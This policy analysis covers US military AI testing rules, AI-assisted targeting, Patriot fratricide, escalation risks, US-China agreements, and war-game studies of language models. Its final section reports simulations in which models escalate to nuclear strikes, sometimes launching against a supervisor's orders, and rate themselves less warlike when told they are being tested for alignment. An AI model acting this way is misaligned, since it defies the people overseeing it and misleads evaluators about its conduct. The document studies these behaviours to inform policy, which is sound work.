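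In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong, or at least misleading. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Liang notes has never had a clear definition.

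The directive's rules for autonomous weapons also may not cover software that chooses targets if a person approves each strike, even when that person has only seconds to decide. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets by itself, wherever it runs. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes tightening the existing definitions instead.

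Trump ordered a revision of the 2023 text by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published the revision, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

Because the directive is policy rather than law, the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive parts of it. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would put the review process into law. It would also require testing against "adaptive adversaries" and a central record of failures and near misses. Liang points out that the bill relies on the operational test office to check these systems, while the administration wants to cut that office's budget. The House committee's version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon.

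Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the coming changes because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should require by law that humans exercise judgement about the use of force.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran was a large operational trial of general-purpose AI. Central Command used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry also cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to a book they cite on Maven, the targeting platform, the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a day.

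None of these figures shows how many of the AI-suggested targets US forces then hit. NOTUS describes the first-day figure as 1,000 attacks, but commanders can reject targets on a list, so the number listed may differ from the number struck.

The pace alone does not prove that people skipped their checks. At ten minutes per target, seven people on duty at all times could check 1,000 targets a day, and about 35 could check 5,000. The quality of the checks is harder to judge. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. Kane and Chaudhry worry that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates will make this bias worse.

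The best-known error of the campaign was a strike on an Iranian girls' school in the first days of the war. According to NOTUS, US forces hit the school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. NOTUS does not report that an AI system selected the school, and a human planner using the same data could have made the same mistake. If the data were at fault, testing only the model would not have prevented the strike. Testers would have had to check the whole process, including the age of the records the model and planners used.

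There is no public error rate for AI-assisted strikes in Iran or for comparable strikes planned without AI, so it is unclear whether AI raised or lowered the rate. More strikes would produce more errors even at the same rate.

### How Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft

The Patriot air defence system was highly automated long before today's AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight successes and one probable success. Patriot crews also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

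In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the problem to the system's automatic mode. Engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

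The Army relied on Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an interception, and it left the war confident in that mode. According to Hawley, it then used less experienced crews and trained them less. The Pentagon meanwhile spent $3 billion to improve Patriot's performance against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

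In the first shootdown, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and the crew trusted the system, as they had been trained to do.

As a safeguard, commanders then put Patriot launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look, but they left the units in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found the F-18 and destroyed it.

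Commanders had adopted the standby procedure only after losing the Tornado, so peacetime testers had probably never tried it. But earlier tests and exercises had revealed other weaknesses. The electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, and operational tests before the war had produced some of the same kinds of incidents. More testing would have helped only if the Army had acted on the results.

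Failures this rare are also hard to find in testing. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,500 flights. By the 3 ÷ n rule, testers would have needed about 61,500 safe flights to show that the true rate was lower than that. Army testers therefore use simulators to present Patriot units with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft. The failure rate was much higher as a share of engagements, since two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

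After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so Hawley thinks the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. The Army later improved its training and oversight, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

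### The case for fielding sooner

Delay can also kill people. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it would not tolerate slow bureaucracy while the threat changes quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Autonomous aircraft could also keep crews out of danger. After Iran shot down an F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

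If a test would certainly find any serious fault, it saves lives overall when:

**chance of a fault × deaths it would cause > lives lost per month of delay × months of delay**

Suppose a new defence against drones would save five lives a month, but the military could delay it by three months to test for a fault that could kill 100 people. About 15 people would die because of the delay. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault exists, testing would save only ten lives on average, so the military should field the system at once. At 20 per cent, testing would save 20 and be worth the wait. These numbers are invented, and a military rarely knows the chance of a fault before it tests. It can also send the system only to the units in most danger while tests continue.

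Critics of the old process have a good case as well. Hawley, who blames the Army for trusting automation too much, also criticises the Pentagon for developing weapons in an "irreversible waterfall", in which officials fix the requirements early and leave most of the serious evaluation until the design is nearly complete. By then there is seldom time or money to change much. He wants developers to try prototypes with experienced users and revise the design as they learn.

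*Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every autonomous system it uses in Ukraine. It recommends that American forces experiment in their own training and exercises, and systematically analyze how the software behaves and where it fails. Like Hawley's advice, this supports testing earlier and more often, but it doesn't support cutting the number of testers.

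Field trials also reveal some faults more reliably than others. A drone crew knows within minutes that its drone has lost the signal. Analysts who use a model to rank targets may never learn that one of the targets was a school, or may learn it months later from a journalist. Very rare failures are unlikely to turn up in a few weeks of trials.

### Whether rivalry caused the changes

Hegseth cited a race to justify accepting more risk, but several of the changes have other explanations. He said the 2025 cuts to the test office would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Kane and Chaudhry trace Hegseth's AI strategy partly to an April 2025 executive order on streamlining defence purchases. The responsible AI council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Trump returned to office. In the Patriot case, the Army neglected known faults for a decade without any rival forcing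 it to hurry.

Commercial developers also release new models every few months, so even a military with no rivals would have to test faster to keep its software current.

Rivalry most clearly affects how much risk officials will accept. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any discussion of the autonomous weapons policy has to include "what the adversaries are doing". Without a race with China, the staff cuts would probably still have happened, but a single 30-day deadline for every kind of use seems much less likely.

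### How China tests military AI

Trump offered no evidence in NSPM-11 for his claim that America's competitors neglect human oversight of military AI. Very little public information exists about how the PLA tests its AI systems, how long the tests take or whether anyone independent checks the results. The Chinese defence experts whose articles Bresnick reviewed doubted that commanders could trust AI in war. Their doubts suggest concern about reliability, but do not show that the PLA tests thoroughly.

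There is slightly more evidence on Russia. *Defining Autonomy* describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous and free of Western ethical and regulatory limits, though it states that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy. Russia is fighting a war, so its choices are a poor guide to what China does in peacetime.

Trump's order to collect more intelligence on foreign AI also covers how other countries govern it. Accurate intelligence on Chinese testing could matter a good deal, because if American officials wrongly believe that China has cut its tests, they may cut their own to keep up. Chinese officials who read about the 30-day rule could make the same mistake about the United States.

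## How a fault or a misread move could widen a conflict

A fault that testers miss may only waste a missile, but it is more dangerous if it harms a rival that can retaliate. In accidental escalation, a conflict starts or grows because of an event no responsible authority ordered, such as a system fault or a false alarm. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately without knowing that the other will treat the act as crossing a line. Better engineering can reduce accidents, but it does much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the equipment is working as intended.

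### Hitting the wrong target

A mistaken strike usually begins with a wrong identification. A crew or a program labels an aircraft hostile, and a weapon destroys it. The country that lost the aircraft then has to decide whether the attack was deliberate and whether to respond. U.S. Patriot crews made this mistake in 2003, but the aircraft they shot down were American and British, so nobody had a reason to retaliate.

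On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for a fighter descending to attack. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, so the crew erred by misreading accurate data under stress rather than by trusting the machine too much. The captain gave the order to fire but did not mean to attack an airliner, which makes the case closer to an accident than to inadvertent escalation.

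Iranian leaders believed that the attack was deliberate. They did not openly retaliate, and about two weeks later they accepted a ceasefire in their war with Iraq, possibly because they feared that the United States was about to join the war against them. A weaker state may back down after a strike it misreads, but a nuclear-armed rival would have less reason to do so.

### Automated systems that react to each other

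Two systems can work as designed and still start a fight that nobody ordered. Suppose a drone swarm flies close to a rival's warship, and the ship's defences track it with targeting radar. The swarm's software classifies this as preparation for an attack and jams the radar. The ship's software classifies the jamming as an attack and fires. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, says that one possible cause of accidental escalation is systems that cannot handle such interactions.

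Autonomous weapons are meant to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from minutes to seconds, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center report by a Harvard study group. In an invented example, each system responds in two seconds and a commander needs a minute to understand the exchange and stop it, so the systems can make 30 responses before the commander stops them. If each response is 20 per cent stronger than the one before, the thirtieth is about 237 times as strong as the opening move. If each is 20 per cent weaker, the exchange soon dies out. The example suggests that the strength of a system's responses matters as much as their speed.

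A real swarm would run out of ammunition long before the thirtieth move, so a runaway exchange is more plausible in jamming or cyberattacks than in gunfire. No such exchange between armed forces is publicly known. The usual comparison is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs that reacted to one another helped drive prices down sharply within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Rival armed forces have no shared body that could impose a pause on both.

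### Less time to check a warning

A false warning does little harm if someone has time to check it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz (2026) worries that AI could take that time away even if no country lets it control nuclear weapons. He describes how leaders who fear a very fast defeat in a conventional war might prepare to launch nuclear missiles as soon as they receive a warning of attack, or give commanders advance permission to launch. Either policy would make a false alarm more dangerous.

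On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently caused the false alarm. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

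Horowitz thinks nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, since his superiors would also have had to believe the warning and could have waited for ground radar to confirm it. But Petrov had only minutes to decide, and his superiors would have had even less time.

Developers would have to train an AI warning system largely on simulated attacks, because there are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, and a simulation might leave out something as odd as sunlight on clouds. Operators might also trust the system more than Petrov trusted Oko. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report and followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

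### Telling a malfunction from an order

When a weapon crosses a border, the country on the other side sees where it went but not why. A damaged engine may leave physical evidence, but a software fault may leave nothing a rival can examine, and the weapon's owner will not want to hand over the code. The owner's claim that it was an accident proves little, because an attacker would have the same reason to say so.

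On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that came down about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and India admitted responsibility only on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance. India refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

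Pakistan did not retaliate. It had tracked a single unarmed missile when the two countries were not in a crisis, so an accident was easy to believe. An accident would have been much harder to believe in May 2025, when India and Pakistan were attacking each other with missiles and drones. India's two days of silence would also have been much more dangerous then, because Pakistan would have had to decide how to respond before hearing an explanation.

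### Deliberate acts that cross an unseen line

Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone on 20 June 2019, and its commanders said the shootdown was deliberate. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off. He said he did so ten minutes beforehand, after learning that about 150 people might die. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead.

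The shootdown could have led to inadvertent escalation. An Iranian commander said that his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby, which suggests that Iran considered destroying a drone a much smaller step. Iran may not have expected the United States to come within minutes of bombing it. Trump first suggested that someone in Iran had fired by mistake. A deliberate act can also look like an accident, which in this case may have made it easier for the United States to hold back.

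Autonomous systems could create more disputes of this kind, because a commander may send a drone where he would not risk a crew. Surveillance could also be misread. A navy might routinely follow a rival's submarines, but if those submarines carry nuclear missiles, the rival may think the navy is preparing a first strike. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make the oceans transparent enough for such tracking, since small underwater drones have little power and cannot easily communicate. A rival that overestimates the tracking system may still be alarmed.

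### From faults to armed responses

Accidental escalation takes several steps, and the chances multiply:

**Armed responses a year = faults × share that harm a rival × share read as deliberate × share answered with force**

The figures below are invented. They compare a cautious military with one that rushes its systems into service.

| | Cautious deployment | Rushed deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults a year | 20 | 40 |
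| Share that harm a rival | 10% | 20% |
| Share of those the rival reads as deliberate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those it answers with force | 10% | 10% |
| **Armed responses a year** | **0.04** | **0.16** |

The cautious military provokes an armed response about once every 25 years, and the hasty one about once every six. Haste mainly changes the first two rows, because less testing leaves more faults in each system and faster fielding puts more systems into service. A larger share of the faults harm a rival if the military sends armed systems close to the rival's forces before learning how those systems fail.

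How the rival reads a fault and whether it uses force depend more on politics, communication and the time available. If better communication halved the share of faults that the rival misread, and greater restraint halved the share of those misread faults that it answered with force, the hasty military would also provoke only 0.04 armed responses a year. But that would require restraint from the rival, which the military can't control the way it controls its own testing.

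A yearly average hides how much a crisis adds to the risk. If one year in ten is a crisis year, and in that year the rival reads 60 per cent of harmful faults as deliberate and answers half of those with force, even the cautious military can expect 0.6 armed responses that year, compared with 0.36 in the nine calm years combined. Keeping unreliable systems away from a rival during a crisis could therefore remove much of the risk.

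An armed response does not always lead to war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses a similar chain to model how smaller wars might draw in great powers, and multiplies by the chance that attempts to calm the conflict fail. If leaders contained nine out of ten armed responses, the hasty military's 0.16 armed responses a year would lead to 0.016 wars a year, or about one every 60 years. The paper warns that its assessments show only whether a risk rises or falls, not by how much. The same caution applies to these estimates, because nobody publishes the number of faults or the other rates.

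### Why accidents seldom become wars

The incidents of 1983, 1988, 2019 and 2022 all ended without a war between the countries involved. Sceptics of accidental war argue that this is normal, because leaders can still choose whether to fight after an accident, and most do not want to. Horowitz adds that leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict grows, which gives them a reason not to automate the most dangerous decisions.

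Four cases are too few to prove this. Even if each incident had a 50 per cent chance of causing a war, all four would end peacefully about one time in 16. Other errors have led to escalation. On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats, and historians now generally agree that the crews had misread their radar and sonar. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force more widely.

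The Tonkin case partly supports the sceptics. North Vietnam had carried out a real attack two days before the false report, and American officials were already considering bombing. An accident is most dangerous when some leaders already want to fight, and in this case the false report helped determine when the bombing began and made it easier to justify.

The Cold War is another reason for confidence that conflicts can be contained, because none of its many proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to communication between the two sides and to their having hours to make decisions. If AI shortens that time, the Cold War becomes weaker evidence that future conflicts will stay contained.

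Losing drones instead of people may also calm a crisis. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, Trump said it made a big difference that nobody had been aboard, and he called a retaliatory strike that would kill 150 people disproportionate. When a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets. But countries may shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. If using uncrewed aircraft halved the chance that a shootdown led to retaliation but tripled the number of shootdowns, the number of armed responses would rise by half.

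AI could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 to detect and assess it, leaders have 20 minutes left. Software that halved the time for detection and assessment would give them 25. A program that clearly warned the Vincennes crew that the aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 lives.

Whether leaders benefit depends on how much they trust the software. Horowitz expects people to trust a new system too much at first and then, after some accidents, too little. An officer who has lost faith in a good system might ignore its correct report that an alarm is false. Horowitz also expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are sure their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. On that reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States.

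### What agreements could prevent

Governments have agreed or proposed several measures, which address different parts of the problem.

| Measure | What it could help prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | A machine launching nuclear weapons after a false warning | A person believing the warning |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Faults and mistaken strikes | Countries that ignore it or stay outside it |
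| Autonomous incidents agreement, proposed | A rival mistaking a malfunction for an attack | Accidents during a war |
| US-Chinese incident channel, 2026 | Long silences after an accident | Whether anyone answers |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons, in drafting | Mistaken strikes and runaway reactions | Whether it will be binding |

Most of these are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. They do not limit how many weapons a country can have.

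In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Neither country gave up much by agreeing, because neither is known to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement would not have changed anything in 1983, when people were already in control. Petrov prevented a mistake because he doubted the warning, but an officer who approved whatever the software reported would also satisfy the agreement.

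Neither country can check that the other is complying with an arms control agreement. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare this problem with that of verifying a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. AI has no equivalent measurement, and methods for examining a model's internals are not yet reliable enough to verify a treaty.

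The political declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, asks countries to test military AI rigorously and train the people who use it. These measures are meant to reduce the number of faults, the first row of the worked example. According to the Belfer Center, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration by November 2024, but China and Russia had not. Garcia notes that countries face no penalty for breaking such voluntary principles. The Pentagon has since cut its independent testing staff, so the declaration does not seem to constrain even the United States much.

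### Explaining an accident to a rival

Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify one another of accidents. A rival that knew what a system was for and had received honest reports of earlier faults would have more reason to believe the next report.

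Horowitz acknowledges that the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. He expects the new one to work best in peacetime, but in the worked example most of the danger comes in a crisis. A country could also lie about a deliberate attack, since nobody can see from outside how autonomous a weapon is. Reports of faults might help a rival exploit them or make its own weapons more reliable. Countries could most easily share information that improves safety without improving performance, but Horowitz admits it is unclear how that would work technically.

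The United States and China took a smaller step after Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a drone strays, the memorandum may matter more than the AI channel, because neither government has made clear whether the channel covers weapons. Lonergan points out that the new arrangements include no enforcement or verification.

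A channel also helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The right people have to take part too. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at talks on military AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

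Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only Xi's view that AI should always remain under human control and does not mention military operations.

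*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. If the understanding covers only the launch of a major operation, it would not apply to a patrol drone that fires by mistake. Two countries that remember an agreement differently could also accuse each other of breaking it, adding to the risk of inadvertent escalation.

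### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 members. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At a conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, 98 countries supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to a campaign group's count reported in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

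Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text on AI weapons grew weaker overnight. Under the draft at about two in the morning, countries were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. An expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere.

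A binding rule that a person must approve each attack could slow automated exchanges and prevent some mistaken strikes. It would not have saved the airliner in 1988 or stopped the Indian missile in 2022, since neither weapon selected its own target. The talks focus more on protecting civilians than on the risk of a wider war, so the agreement may not require countries to report accidents to one another.

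Supporters could take the treaty to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Garcia warns that the major military powers might then stay out of it. That would limit the treaty's effect on escalation, because accidents between those powers would be the most dangerous.

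## What war games and simulations show about escalation

Too few real incidents have occurred to show how AI affects the risk of escalation, so researchers also study invented crises. In a war game, people play leaders or commanders and choose how to respond as events unfold. Researchers now put language models in the same roles. Experienced people have often shown restraint in these games, though overconfidence and gaps in intelligence made some of them more aggressive. The models' behaviour depends heavily on how researchers set up the test.

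### Games with experienced people

In the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues describe a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the game's scenario, which Yuna Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China dominates the region while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and everyone has autonomous systems. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. Wong and colleagues think machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

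A survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), suggests why a government might threaten to use nuclear weapons automatically. Participants found a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out, because leaders would then find it harder to back down. That difficulty also makes an accident more dangerous.

The RAND game shows that fast systems could plausibly cause escalation, but not how often they would. To show that autonomy was the cause, researchers would have to run the same crisis with other players and without autonomous systems.

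CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from early 2023 that compared players who knew how advanced a rival's military AI was with players who did not. The organisers randomly assigned the 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, to the two groups. The players led a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival. The organisers scripted the rival's moves, which escalated to missile strikes on the ally and then to attacks on the players' own radars and air bases.

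The groups chose similarly forceful responses in the first round and later gave similar estimates of nuclear risk. But in the third round, the players who didn't know the rival's AI capabilities chose more aggressive conventional attacks. CSIS thinks they were using force to make up for missing intelligence. If so, secrecy about military AI could make a crisis worse.

The game had too few players to show that this knowledge usually makes no difference. If 30 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other would choose a forceful option, an experiment with about 15 people in each group would miss that difference roughly four times in five. The third-round result is also uncertain, because the researchers made at least six comparisons, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. The rival had AI in both groups and the players had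 no AI adviser of their own, so the game tested the effect of not knowing about a rival's AI rather than the effect of using AI.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who leads war games at the Hoover Institution, ran much larger games with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) covers games played by 580 people between 2018 and 2020. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, and some knew their own system was vulnerable to one. Fear of this vulnerability gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Teams with the cyber weapon posed the greater danger because overconfidence in it encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to automate launches or delegate authority over them.

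These games concerned cyber weapons, but they suggest that a country with a new military advantage may be more dangerous in a crisis than a rival that fears that advantage. This is a reason to be cautious about fielding military AI first, even if the first version works.

Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) compares responses to the loss of a drone and of a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone generally chose milder responses, which fits President Trump's explanation of his restraint towards Iran in 2019. RAND found that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, possibly because a rival risks less retaliation by attacking a drone. Lin-Greenberg's comparison is good evidence that the type of aircraft affects the response, but it does not show whether countries with more drones would have fewer clashes overall.

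### The first tests of language models

Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times per model. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five models escalated at first, and some escalated suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 later models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. In their simulations, models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

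Neither study compared the models with people, but Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did, using a crisis game from the Hoover Institution (2023) about the United States and China in 2026. An American carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 human players were national security experts. The models' choices broadly resembled theirs but could be more aggressive, and changed more with the details of the scenario. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, so the models simulated particular groups of people poorly.

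All these models are old, and their escalation rates are weak evidence of how current models behave. The comparison with experts is still useful, because without one nobody can tell whether a model is unusually aggressive or whether the scenario would lead most people to use force.

### Nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

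In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves, including threats. No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini, in one game, chose it deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the simulation escalated to all-out war. Payne had given every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe by accident, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. The rule shows how a small chance of error becomes much more dangerous once a player is already close to the most extreme option.

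GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without one, the median of its most extreme moves was to deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward, and the model lost every game against another model. With a deadline, the median was between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so, and GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent of its games.

The deadline may not have caused the whole change, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. One scenario included the statement that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", so a model that attacked early was partly following the prompt.

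The scoring also rewarded force, because the side with the more forceful action gained territory and a large enough gain ended the game. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models' input described the options without their scores but showed who was gaining territory. The 95 per cent figure may overstate actual nuclear use, because Payne ranked threats against cities above a limited nuclear strike.

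The win rates are rough estimates because they come from only 21 games. The results are good evidence that models can move quickly to nuclear threats and strikes under rules like these, but they don't show how often the same models would do so in a different crisis.

### Tests of newer models

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios. They asked each version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, under 2 per cent of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, and 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model, recommended a nuclear threat.

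The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model's recommendation was nuclear in some runs and non-nuclear in others. A staff that asked only once could therefore get advice that would change if it asked again.

In a study by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The researchers note that the gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. They did not ask human experts the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models made nuclear threats more readily than people would.

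Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt stated that the model's leaders expected it to win. Each model made the decision 30 times for every combination of scenario and language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing, but never when it was level or ahead.

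The language a model reasoned in affected launch rates more than the language of the prompt did. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

Models may also act differently when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began, "You are tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models gave lower ratings with the added sentence.

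The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' ratings. Without it, that factor was the chance of success for 17 models. With it, the factor was civilian deaths for 12 models, mainly because the chance of success mattered less. A military that used only an obvious safety test could therefore overestimate a model's restraint. Chupilkin does not claim that the models deliberately deceived anyone.

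A change of emphasis can also make models escalate more. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight models it tested escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion, including Claude Opus 4.7, the least escalatory of them.

### Why one model gives such different results

Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

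| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for up to 12 to 20 turns | Reached that level in all 8 games |
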